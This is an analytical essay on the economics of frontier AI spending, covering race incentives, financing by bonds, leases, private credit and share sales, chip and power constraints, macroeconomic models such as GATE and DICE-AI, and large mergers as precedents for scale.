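In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team takes more care the further ahead it is. Even a company that believed the winner would take everything might therefore slow down alone. Karpf (2026), a critic of Anthropic, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race in September. A leader that gives up part of a few months' lead behaves roughly as the model predicts.

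In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. If so, good safety practices help a developer compete for staff. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this is a poor trade, because Anthropic's example also leads others to race towards superintelligence, and the safety practices they copy are inadequate.

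Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training. Another pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

Even a genuine delay has little effect if other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, would have a larger effect. If adopted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of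 AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They used the same forecasting model as Lifland, so the two estimates are not independent.

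Developers could slow down at less cost to themselves if they agreed to do it together. In the five-developer contest, halving every budget from $160 billion to $80 billion would leave each developer's chance of winning unchanged and triple its expected gain, from $40 billion to $120 billion. But if the other four kept to the agreement, a developer that broke it and spent $246 billion could expect to gain $189 billion.

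Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), addresses this problem by proposing that outside evaluators work inside each company to check that it keeps its commitments. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favourably. But Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

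## Limits from finance, chips and power

A developer may not be able to raise enough money for its best budget, and the money it does raise may buy less computing than it expected. In the running example, the best budget is $322 billion, which gives an expected gain of $478 billion. With only $200 billion, the developer would still have a 63 percent chance of success and an expected gain of $432 billion. With only $100 billion, these would fall to 39 percent and $293 billion. One more dollar would then add about $3 to its expected winnings, so the developer would have good reason to accept money on expensive terms.

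### Where the money comes from

Developers and the hyperscalers that supply them have seven main ways to pay for computing. These differ in who loses money if customers buy less AI than expected.

| Source | What the provider of the money gets | Who bears the loss if demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | Nothing new | The company's existing shareholders |
| New shares | Part of all future profit | New and existing shareholders |
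| Bonds | Fixed interest | Shareholders first, then bondholders |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds) | Higher interest, often with a claim on the data centre | The project's owners first, then the fund's investors |
| Leases | Rent | The tenant until the lease ends, then the building's owner and its lenders |
| Supplier financing | Sales, plus interest or shares | The supplier, which can lose both its investment and its customer |
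| Long-term purchase commitments | Guaranteed sales | The buyer, or the seller if the buyer can't pay |

Operating cash no longer covers the hyperscalers' spending. In August 2026 S&P Global Ratings forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would all spend more than their operations brought in during 2026 and 2027, and would not recover until 2029. That recovery depends on revenue growing faster and capex growing more slowly in 2028, as S&P's models generally assume. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' combined shortfall to peak at about $200 billion in 2027. If their capex that year is $1.3 trillion, operating cash will still pay for roughly 85 percent of it.

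Anthropic's November listing and a private sale alongside it raised a record $119.5 billion, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier figure of $81 billion left out the private sale and the underwriters' option to buy extra shares. SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic sold about 8 percent of the company at a valuation near $1.5 trillion, well below the $1.8–2.0 trillion expected in October. After fees it keeps about $117 billion, on top of the $131 billion it already had. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts the commitments that fall due in the twelve months after September at $70.7 billion. At that rate the company could pay its commitments for more than three years without earning anything, though the bills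 will rise.

Hyperscalers have turned to bonds. By Brill's count, Amazon has issued about $99 billion of debt in 2026, Alphabet about $80 billion, Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, and Microsoft none. Hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia issued $225 billion of bonds in the first half of 2026, according to S&P figures reported by Fortune (2026). MUFG's *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025) had forecast that corporate debt would supply only $200 billion for data centres worldwide between 2025 and 2028. A broader Federal Reserve measure of debt related to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

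MUFG expected private credit to supply $800 billion, more than half of all outside financing for data centres. Often a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, borrows to build a data centre and repays the loan from the rent. If the tenant leaves at the end of the lease and nobody else wants the building, the lenders can lose money. Some tenants therefore agree to bear that loss by giving a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the building is worth less than an agreed sum.

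Much of what hyperscalers owe does not yet count as debt. EconoTimes reports Federal Reserve figures of more than $1 trillion for leases that have not begun and more than $2 trillion for guarantees and contract commitments. Moody's will add the leases to its measure of the companies' debt once the leases start, according to its paper *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). The totals overstate the burden in one respect, because most of the amounts are undiscounted. If $1 trillion of rent fell due evenly over 15 years, it would be worth about $570 billion today at a discount rate of 8 percent.

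Suppliers also finance their own customers. Broadcom sells computing equipment to Anthropic, offers it loans to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google and AMD together bought $12.5 billion of shares in the private sale, but Zinner points out that this money counts towards financing they had already promised on certain conditions. Suppliers may also invest less than planned. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but bought a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). If demand fell, a supplier in Broadcom's position could lose orders, loan repayments and the value of its stake in the customer at the same time.

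### Commitments that outlast the customers

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for computing power at face value, including upper limits that the buyers may never reach. OpenAI accounts for $730 billion and Anthropic for $672 billion. Anthropic can't cancel roughly $440 billion of its contracts, except in a few cases such as a serious breach by the supplier.

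Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than the company has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of its contracts let customers leave with little or no notice. In June, customers were under contract for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. For each of those dollars, Anthropic has about $41 of commitments it can't cancel. The company has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years, which would move some of the risk to them.

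OpenAI's plans depend more on outside money. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI projected that it would use up $278 billion of cash. In November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Raising $278 billion at that price would mean selling about a fifth of the company.

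If OpenAI could not pay, much of the loss would fall on Oracle, which has a contract with it worth about $300 billion. Oracle is borrowing to build the data centres. PPC Land reports that S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB, two steps above "junk", as its cash deficit widened to $42 billion. Oracle said in November, after raising another $20 billion, that it had all the money it needed to deliver the contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That money came from shares and bonds, with planned financing from suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). It lets Oracle finish building the data centres, but it doesn't make OpenAI more likely to pay.

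### Shareholders who can't vote against a budget

Shareholders who think a company is spending too much can normally vote out its directors, but Anthropic's public shareholders can't. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a majority of the board answers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, hold shares with no vote on general matters.

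Unhappy shareholders can still sell, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive for a company to raise money. This matters little to Anthropic while it has nearly $250 billion in hand. The founders also have a financial reason for caution, since each holds about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price. But they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, and the company is legally required to balance profit against the public benefit.

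Founders with this much control could spend more than the best budget because they care about the technology for its own sake. They could also spend less than shareholders want, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model by six weeks. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. Weak voting rights have therefore not usually meant poor returns, although the companies that can impose such terms tend to be the ones investors most want to own.

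### Why lenders stop before the break-even ceiling

A shareholder can accept a high risk of failure if the prize is large enough. A lender receives the same repayment whether the system is worth $500 billion or $10 trillion, so a larger prize does little to compensate it for a larger risk. At the running example's break-even ceiling of $993 billion, even a successful project would leave only $7 billion to pay interest. A lender asked to finance the whole budget would refuse at a budget far below that ceiling.

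Suppose a lender provides $100 billion for three years to buy chips, and the project has an 80 percent chance of success. If the project fails, the lender sells the chips. If new chips keep improving at the recent rate, the old ones would sell for about $30 billion. To earn an average of 5 percent a year, the lender would have to charge about 11 percent annual interest. If the chips were worthless by then, it would have to charge 13 percent.

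Large companies pay much less than this. According to Brill, investment-grade bonds yield a little under 0.8 percentage points more than government bonds. If lenders lose 70 percent of their money in a default, that premium covers a default rate of only about 1 percent a year. Buyers of Amazon's or Google's bonds rely on revenue from retail, advertising and cloud services to repay them. An independent laboratory has no such business, so lenders have to judge the AI project itself.

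How quickly chips lose value limits how much a developer can borrow against them. Suppose a lender wants the chips always to be worth at least as much as the remaining debt. If a new chip loses a third of its value each year and the developer repays in equal steps over six years, the lender can safely provide about 60 percent of the purchase price. With repayment over three years, it can lend the full price, but the developer has half as long to find the money. According to Brill, lenders are asking for faster repayment and prefer finished data centres to ones under construction. Brill manages bond funds at the investment firm Invesco and is holding money back in the hope of better terms, so this account may exaggerate how firmly lenders are insisting on these conditions.

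Lenders also know less about the project than the developer does. In 1981 Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained why this can lead lenders to refuse to lend more at any interest rate. For example, if half of all borrowers succeed nine times in ten, the other half succeed six times in ten, and those who fail repay nothing, a lender that can't tell the two groups apart must charge 33 percent interest to break even on average. A safe borrower whose project would return 25 percent if it succeeded would turn the loan down. That would leave the lender with the risky borrowers, whom it would have to charge 67 percent. Higher rates can also tempt borrowers to take more risk, because they keep the gains and share the losses with the lender. AI laboratories keep their research results secret, which makes the problem worse.

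A lender may set a maximum loan instead of charging a higher interest rate. That maximum can fall suddenly if the borrower loses its investment-grade rating, because many bond funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt. Oracle is now two steps from losing that rating. A state guarantee would raise the maximum, because taxpayers would bear the loss if the borrower defaulted.

### When more money mostly raises prices

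A developer that has raised the money still has to find chips, memory, power and somewhere to put them. If spending on equipment rises by 60 percent while the price of a given amount of computing capacity rises by 25 percent, the capacity bought rises by

1.60 ÷ 1.25 − 1 = 28 percent.

If a tenth of the money also goes to advance payments for equipment that arrives the following year, this year's purchases rise by only 15 percent.

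Forecasts already include these effects. In October TrendForce raised its forecast of the nine largest cloud companies' capex growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 percent. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) lists three main reasons: TrendForce expects equipment prices to rise, component shortages are pushing up price quotes, and some suppliers demand advance payment. The extra ten points come to about $96 billion on 2026 spending of $957 billion, and little of that increase would buy additional computing power in 2027.

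How much prices rise depends on how readily suppliers can expand. Let ε be the percentage by which supply grows when prices rise by 1 percent. If buyers multiply their spending by s, then

price rises by a factor of s^(1/(1 + ε)), and capacity by a factor of s^(ε/(1 + ε)).

The sum above corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If ε were 0.5, the same 60 percent increase in spending would raise prices by 37 percent and capacity by only 17 percent. If suppliers couldn't expand at all, prices would rise by the full 60 percent. New chip and memory factories take years to build, so ε is much lower over one year than over five.

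A single developer can usually get more chips by outbidding others, but developers can't all do so at once. Suppose the five developers in the earlier contest each raised their $160 billion budgets by a tenth while the supply of computing stayed fixed. Nobody's chance of winning would change, and suppliers would collect another $80 billion.

In the running example, higher prices have the same kind of effect as chips that wear out sooner. If computing accounts for half of K, a 25 percent increase in its price raises the best budget to $336 billion but lowers the chance of success to about 78 percent and the expected gain to $439 billion. An AI budget can therefore rise because of scarcity as well as confidence.

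### How fast computing capacity is growing

Shortages have slowed the growth of computing power but not stopped it. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

A dollar has bought about 49 percent more chip performance each year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in total performance requires spending on chips to rise by only about 68 percent a year. The nine cloud companies' total capex grew faster than that in 2026, more than doubling. Higher prices for memory and other components would produce such a gap, but the comparison is rough because capex also pays for buildings and for equipment that isn't running yet.

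Capacity has grown faster for some uses, such as running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. By mid-2026, all the chips sold to date could do 4.6 times as much of this work as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026). Epoch AI attributes the increase largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow.

### Power, sites and local votes

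Chips earn nothing until they have electricity. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, including $25 billion for chips, and waits six months after completion for a grid connection. At a required return of 10 percent, the delay costs about $1.9 billion in financing. The chips also lose around 18 percent of their value, or $4.5 billion, during the wait. The developer would therefore have paid up to $6.4 billion more for a site that already had power, so owners of such sites can charge a great deal. A developer can reduce the loss by ordering chips only when it is sure of the power, but it may then have to wait longer for them.

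Finding sites has also become a political problem. On 3 November 2026 US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 measures to restrict construction in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

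Forty-one local votes leave most of the country open, so developers will move some projects elsewhere rather than cancel them. But a large site needs land, power and local consent in the same place, and each vote rules out some possible sites. Developers can try to win consent by paying for new power lines or cleaner generators, which adds to the cost of each project. Paying more can't speed up every step, because equipment makers have waiting lists and permits take time.

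Suppliers build more capacity when buyers commit years ahead or pay in advance. A developer that wants far more computing in 2029 may therefore have to sign contracts in 2027, before it knows whether its next model will work or how many customers it will have. If neither shareholders nor lenders will finance those contracts, some of the factories and power stations the developer needs won't exist in 2029, even if it can afford them by then.

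## Models of the whole economy, and what current spending implies

A single developer can treat wages, interest rates and world output as given, but AI investment equal to several percent of the economy would change all three. Economists have therefore also modelled the whole economy. They either start from assumptions about what AI can do and calculate the best level of investment, or start from what companies spend and calculate what investors must believe.

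### How the GATE model works

The most detailed forward calculation uses a model that Epoch AI released in March 2025 and described in the paper *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power automates work, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment.

GATE measures computing power as effective compute, the number of operations that chips perform multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Investors can buy more chips or fund research on better chips and algorithms. A better algorithm raises the effective compute of every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only chips bought later. Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought this distinction captured something very real about the industry.

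Buying chips quickly costs extra, because factories and suppliers can't expand overnight. If a purchase at list price would add a fraction x to the existing stock, its actual cost, as a fraction of that stock's value, is

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a),

where a and χ set how steeply costs rise. Suppose that a is one year and χ is 3. Adding 10 percent to the stock in a year then costs 10 percent more than the list price. Doubling the stock costs 2.3 times the list price, and tripling it costs 4.3 times. These adjustment costs are the model's main reason to spread investment over several years.

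Training determines which tasks AI can do. Once effective compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. For example, if AI already does 10 percent of tasks and full automation is four tenfold steps beyond the threshold, each step automates another 22.5 percent. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the four steps could take as little as four years. "Digital workers" do the automated tasks, using the computing power that is left over from training.

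Tasks that only people can do limit the output of the rest of the economy, since a factory with unlimited designs still needs someone to build them. This limit is fairly weak under GATE's default settings. If AI did a share f of all tasks in unlimited quantity, while workers did not switch tasks and other capital stayed the same, output would be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − f). Automating 30 percent of tasks would raise output by 43 percent, and automating half would double it. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, automating 30 percent would raise output by 80 percent.

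Finally, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital. The planner tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over the following decades, discounting future well-being at 5 percent a year.

### Why GATE's best investment is so large

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, under their model's default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. Actual spending on data centres worldwide is a little over $1 trillion in 2026.

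The figure is high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of their work, reaching that point even a year sooner could be worth tens of trillions of dollars. The planner therefore spends heavily long before AI produces much. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, described a similar default result, 20 percent of world output, as unrealistic. It attributed this to the assumption that software can replace people in every task, when many tasks would also require robots or other equipment.

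Potlogea and Ho tried settings that weaken the case for investing. First they had the planner count each dollar of research as ten cents, to imitate companies that can't keep all the benefits of their discoveries. Investment in 2025 barely changed, partly because research in GATE has steeply diminishing returns. At the default setting for chip research, a tenth of the money still buys 72 percent of the progress. The planner also still counts the full benefit of every chip it buys, whereas a developer that captures only a small share of the benefits would lose most of the benefit from chips too. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much a private company should invest.

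Doubt about the technology had a larger effect. When Potlogea and Ho added a 50 percent chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks, the best investment fell to about 15 percent of world output. A higher discount rate or steeper adjustment costs would also reduce investment.

GATE has no companies, prices or competition, and its planner optimises for society. A private developer's budget can be much smaller than the planner's, because the developer keeps only part of the value it creates, or larger, because it is racing competitors.

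The model's growth forecasts are another reason for caution. Under its default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which amazed the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* and which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warns users that the model's numbers are unreliable and that its solver can make mistakes. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration against real-world data as unfinished work. GATE shows that full automation, if enough computing power can deliver it, could justify many times today's investment, but it can't show whether the right multiple is five or twenty-five.

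### A best investment rate that falls and then rises

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. The resulting model, DICE-AI, also has a planner who optimises for society.

Ye and colleagues consider two futures. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100. Without AI, growth would slow to 1.8 percent.

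In both cases, the best share of output to invest in AI first falls and later rises, because AI affects the economy in two ways. It speeds up innovation, which pays best at the start. As ideas become harder to find, each dollar spent this way adds less to growth, so on its own this effect would make the best investment rate fall over time. AI also automates work, which DICE-AI represents as a gradual rise in the exponent γ in

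output = A × K^γ × L^(1 − γ),

where A is productivity, K is capital and L is labour. A higher γ is worth more when each worker has more capital, and the effect takes decades to build up. On its own, automation would therefore make the best investment rate rise. Innovation dominates at first and automation later.

If AI resembles information technology, the best rate is about 2 percent of output in 2050 and 3.3 to 3.7 percent in 2100. If it resembles an industrial revolution, the rate in 2100 is 5.1 percent with weak climate policy and 12.7 percent if governments limit warming to 2°C. The rate is lower with weak policy because climate damage reduces future output, and with it the return on AI.

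The paper's figures for climate spending imply how much DICE-AI would invest in AI at the start. Under the best climate policy, the planner spends about $40 billion on cutting emissions in 2025. That is roughly 1 cent for every dollar of AI investment in the first future and 0.2 cents in the second, which implies AI investment of about $4 trillion and $20 trillion. The published ratios are heavily rounded, so the second figure could be between $14 trillion and $30 trillion. That range includes GATE's $25 trillion, so the two models give roughly similar answers for how much society should invest if AI is transformative.

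The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Ye and colleagues chose the strength of AI's effects to match past industrial revolutions. The growth that justifies the investment is therefore an assumption. Investors cannot use either model to determine which future they face.

### What investors would have to believe

Wachter and Wachter use the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to infer how much more productive AI must have become to justify it. That spending was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, a rise from 0.6 to 2.4 percent of US GDP. They assume that these companies invest until the last dollar earns only the return that investors require.

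The calculation treats the $155 billion of 2022 as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. Now suppose that AI becomes m times as productive. In the model, the companies then want m times as much equipment. They buy the difference in the first year, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Over four years they spend

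$620 billion × (1.75 × m − 0.75).

Actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2.45 trillion, which gives an m of about 2.7. Either companies believe that AI's productivity has risen by that factor, or they are investing at a loss.

Updating the forecasts to the companies' latest plans barely changes the result; the timing of the spending matters more. The formula assumes a rush of purchases in 2024, but most of the spending comes in 2026 and 2027, so much of the equipment will still be nearly new at the end of the period. Adding up the stock year by year gives a factor of 3.5.

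The increase applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3 percent of output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity would raise GDP by about 5 percent. Wachter and Wachter then consider possible further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, giving each a 50 percent chance.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | AI investment a year afterwards |
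|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25 percent | 5 percent | 8 percent | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent | $1.2 trillion |
| Singularity | Two | 25 percent | 58 percent | 39 percent | $3.2 trillion |

Only the 2.7 comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances because 50 percent represents maximum uncertainty, so the spending is not evidence that a 20 or 58 percent gain is likely.

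The last column shows that in the moderate scenario, annual investment falls by about 60 percent from the $1.09 trillion forecast for 2027, even though investors are right about AI so far. That drop would hurt companies that sell computing power. Once their buyers have the equipment they want, they only need to replace it. Spending can stay at its present level only if AI keeps improving enough to justify more equipment.

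Current spending also falls well short of what the boldest forecasts would justify. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year. That would add $52 trillion to annual output, about 22 times what their AI sector would produce after the first jump. Reaching that level would take roughly three more jumps, one more than in the singularity scenario.

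### Other explanations for the same spending

The inference from spending to belief fails if companies have other reasons to invest. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that in a race each company may spend as if it will win, even though they can't all win. To test this, they repeat the calculation for each company. The required factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so they conclude that the implied belief is strong in every case.

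This test compares each company with its own business in 2022, but the winner of a race would also take over its rivals' customers. By the same formula, Amazon's $700 billion of spending would support about $510 billion of equipment, less than the $620 billion that all five companies owned before the boom. If Amazon expected to serve the whole market alone, its spending would make sense even if AI hadn't become more productive. The total for the five companies could therefore largely reflect rivalry.

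Investors might also be spending because another jump in productivity is possible. In the model, a 50 percent chance of such a jump next year makes companies want 78 percent more equipment now. If they already believe in that chance, a productivity increase of about 1.9 times explains the spending as well as one of 2.7 times. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed contracts for computing power in anticipation of models that don't exist yet.

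Cheap capital would have a similar effect. The required return cancels out of the calculation only if it stays constant. If it had fallen from 15 to 8 percent, companies would want a third more equipment at any level of productivity, and the factor would drop to 2.0. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen. Higher returns on riskier projects would support their view, but hyperscalers can still borrow at rates only slightly above the government's.

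The companies may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s but prefer the comparison with American railways. The network grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and the country later abandoned 63 percent of it. By then income per person had nearly tripled, and the lines were redundant because of the car, not because the railways had failed. The example shows that an investment boom can leave surplus equipment and still reflect a real advance, but it doesn't show that the people who paid for the tracks earned a good return.

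Spending could instead understate the true increase in productivity, because cautious managers may invest too little and companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. Given all these possibilities, the 2.7 is a rough indication of investors' optimism, not a measurement of what AI can do.

### Two cautious estimates from 2024

The economist Daron Acemoglu instead used a task-based estimate, which multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost saving on that work. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Potlogea and Ho give the corresponding increase in US GDP as less than 2 percent.

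Wachter and Wachter describe even their moderate scenario as an order of magnitude above task-based estimates, but this compares their figure for GDP with Acemoglu's for productivity. Their 5 percent is closer to three times Acemoglu's estimate for GDP.

Task-based estimates depend heavily on their inputs. *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs expected a gain of nearly 10 percent. It attributes the gap between their estimate and Acemoglu's to his very conservative assumptions about how many tasks AI would affect, how much it would save and how many new tasks it would create. Those assumptions look too low against newer figures. AI could save $4.2 trillion a year on US wages, about 13 percent of GDP, but only if every employer made full use of it. Firms in the survey of financial executives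 credited AI with a 1.8 percent gain in labour productivity in 2025 alone, about as much as Acemoglu expected for GDP in a decade. However, executives may overestimate the effect of a tool they have just paid for, and Wachter and Wachter note that the boom does not yet show up in productivity statistics.

Martens, a researcher at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, worried mainly about costs. If the trend up to 2023 continued, a single training run would cost $60 billion by 2030 and nearly $6 trillion by 2035. Martens estimated that productivity in advanced economies would have to grow by 3 percent a year to sustain the trend even to 2030. Growth that fast seemed unlikely because companies usually have to reorganise their work before a new technology pays off, and productivity can fall in the meantime. If returns did not cover costs, investment would collapse in an "AI winter".

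The most expensive known training runs still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the trend would have brought them to nearly $2 billion by 2026. But infrastructure spending has risen much sooner than Martens expected. Martens thought global spending on AI hardware might exceed $1 trillion by the mid-2030s, and worldwide data-centre spending passed that level in 2026, although it includes buildings and ordinary servers.

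OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 2.6 times as much as in the first. At that rate, they would take in $108 billion a year. Even if they spent all of it on hardware, it would cover only about a quarter of the $417 billion a year that the five large companies must earn from their equipment by the end of 2027 to replace what wears out. The rest has to come from advertising, ordinary cloud services and other AI customers.

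The cloud companies point to their order books as evidence that the revenue will come. In early 2026 Microsoft had contracts for $627 billion of future business, Oracle $553 billion and Google's cloud division $460 billion, according to Wachter and Wachter. A large part of the demand for computing comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since signed contracts worth up to $1.4 trillion with various suppliers. Those orders depend on the two laboratories' own forecasts, so they add little independent evidence that AI will earn enough to pay for the equipment.

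## Corporate mergers and public programmes as measures of scale

The best budget in the running example, $322 billion, is about 1 percent of US GDP. No developer has spent that much on one project, so forecasters look for other cases of a single board or legislature committing a comparable sum. According to Hadshar, participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament who expected high spending on AI often started from company budgets or the cost of earlier megaprojects. A precedent shows that somebody was once willing and able to commit that much, though someone might still commit more. It is a good guide only if the earlier commitment carried a similar risk.

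### The largest mergers

Buying another company is often the largest single decision a board makes. Four of the biggest deals were:

| Deal | Value at the time | In 2026 dollars | How the buyer paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone and Mannesmann, 2000 | $203 billion | about $390 billion | Shares |
| AOL and Time Warner, announced in 2000 | about $165 billion | about $310 billion | Shares |
| Verizon and Vodafone's stake in Verizon Wireless, 2013 | $130 billion | about $180 billion | Nearly half in cash |
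| SpaceX and xAI, 2026 | $250 billion | $250 billion | Shares, with a cash option for some executives |

SpaceX's purchase of the AI developer xAI broke a record that Vodafone had held for more than 25 years, according to Wang and Roulette's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. But US consumer prices are about 1.9 times what they were in 2000, so Vodafone's deal is still much larger after adjusting for inflation.

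The price of xAI is also a poor measure of what SpaceX gave up, because SpaceX paid mostly in shares. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, worth about $75.50 at $527 per SpaceX share. Some executives could take cash instead at almost exactly that price. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners ended up with a fifth of the combined company. If the deal had valued both companies at half as much, the same exchange of shares would have priced xAI at $125 billion and left everybody with the same stakes. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so no negotiation between independent parties tested the price.

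Even when the price is real, a merger buys a business that already exists, so a board that approves a $200 billion merger would not necessarily risk the same sum on an AI project. Suppose a company worth $800 billion pays $200 billion for a business that turns out to be worth $150 billion. If it paid in cash, it loses $50 billion. If it paid in new shares, the sellers own a fifth of the combined company and bear $10 billion of that loss, leaving $40 billion for the original shareholders. If the company instead spends the $200 billion on an AI project that fails, and half the money went on chips that can be resold three years later for 30 percent of their original price, it recovers $30 billion and loses $170 billion.

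Verizon's deal comes closest to a real outlay, since the company paid about $59 billion in cash, $49 billion of which it raised in one bond sale. But its lenders could assess a mobile network that already had millions of paying customers. Their willingness to lend therefore better indicates how much a hyperscaler can borrow against its existing business than how much a laboratory can borrow for a system nobody has built.

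### How the buyers fared

Economists often judge a merger by how the buyer's share price moves, relative to the market, when the buyer announces the deal. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003), in *Do shareholders of acquiring firms gain from acquisitions?*, added up these changes for deals between 1980 and 2001. Shareholders of small buyers gained $8 billion, while those of large buyers lost $226 billion. The buyer's size usually mattered more than whether it paid in cash or shares.

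The worst losses came at the end of the period. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005), the same three economists found that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion from 1998 to 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions. These losses exceeded the sellers' gains by $134 billion. Without a small number of deals by companies with extremely high valuations, buyers' shareholders would have gained overall. In the whole of the 1980s, they lost $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, which was less than the sellers gained.

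Some of that loss may have had little to do with the mergers. When a company pays with its own shares, investors may suspect that it thinks they are overpriced and mark the price down for that reason alone. The pattern is still worrying for AI investment, because highly valued companies are again making the largest commitments.

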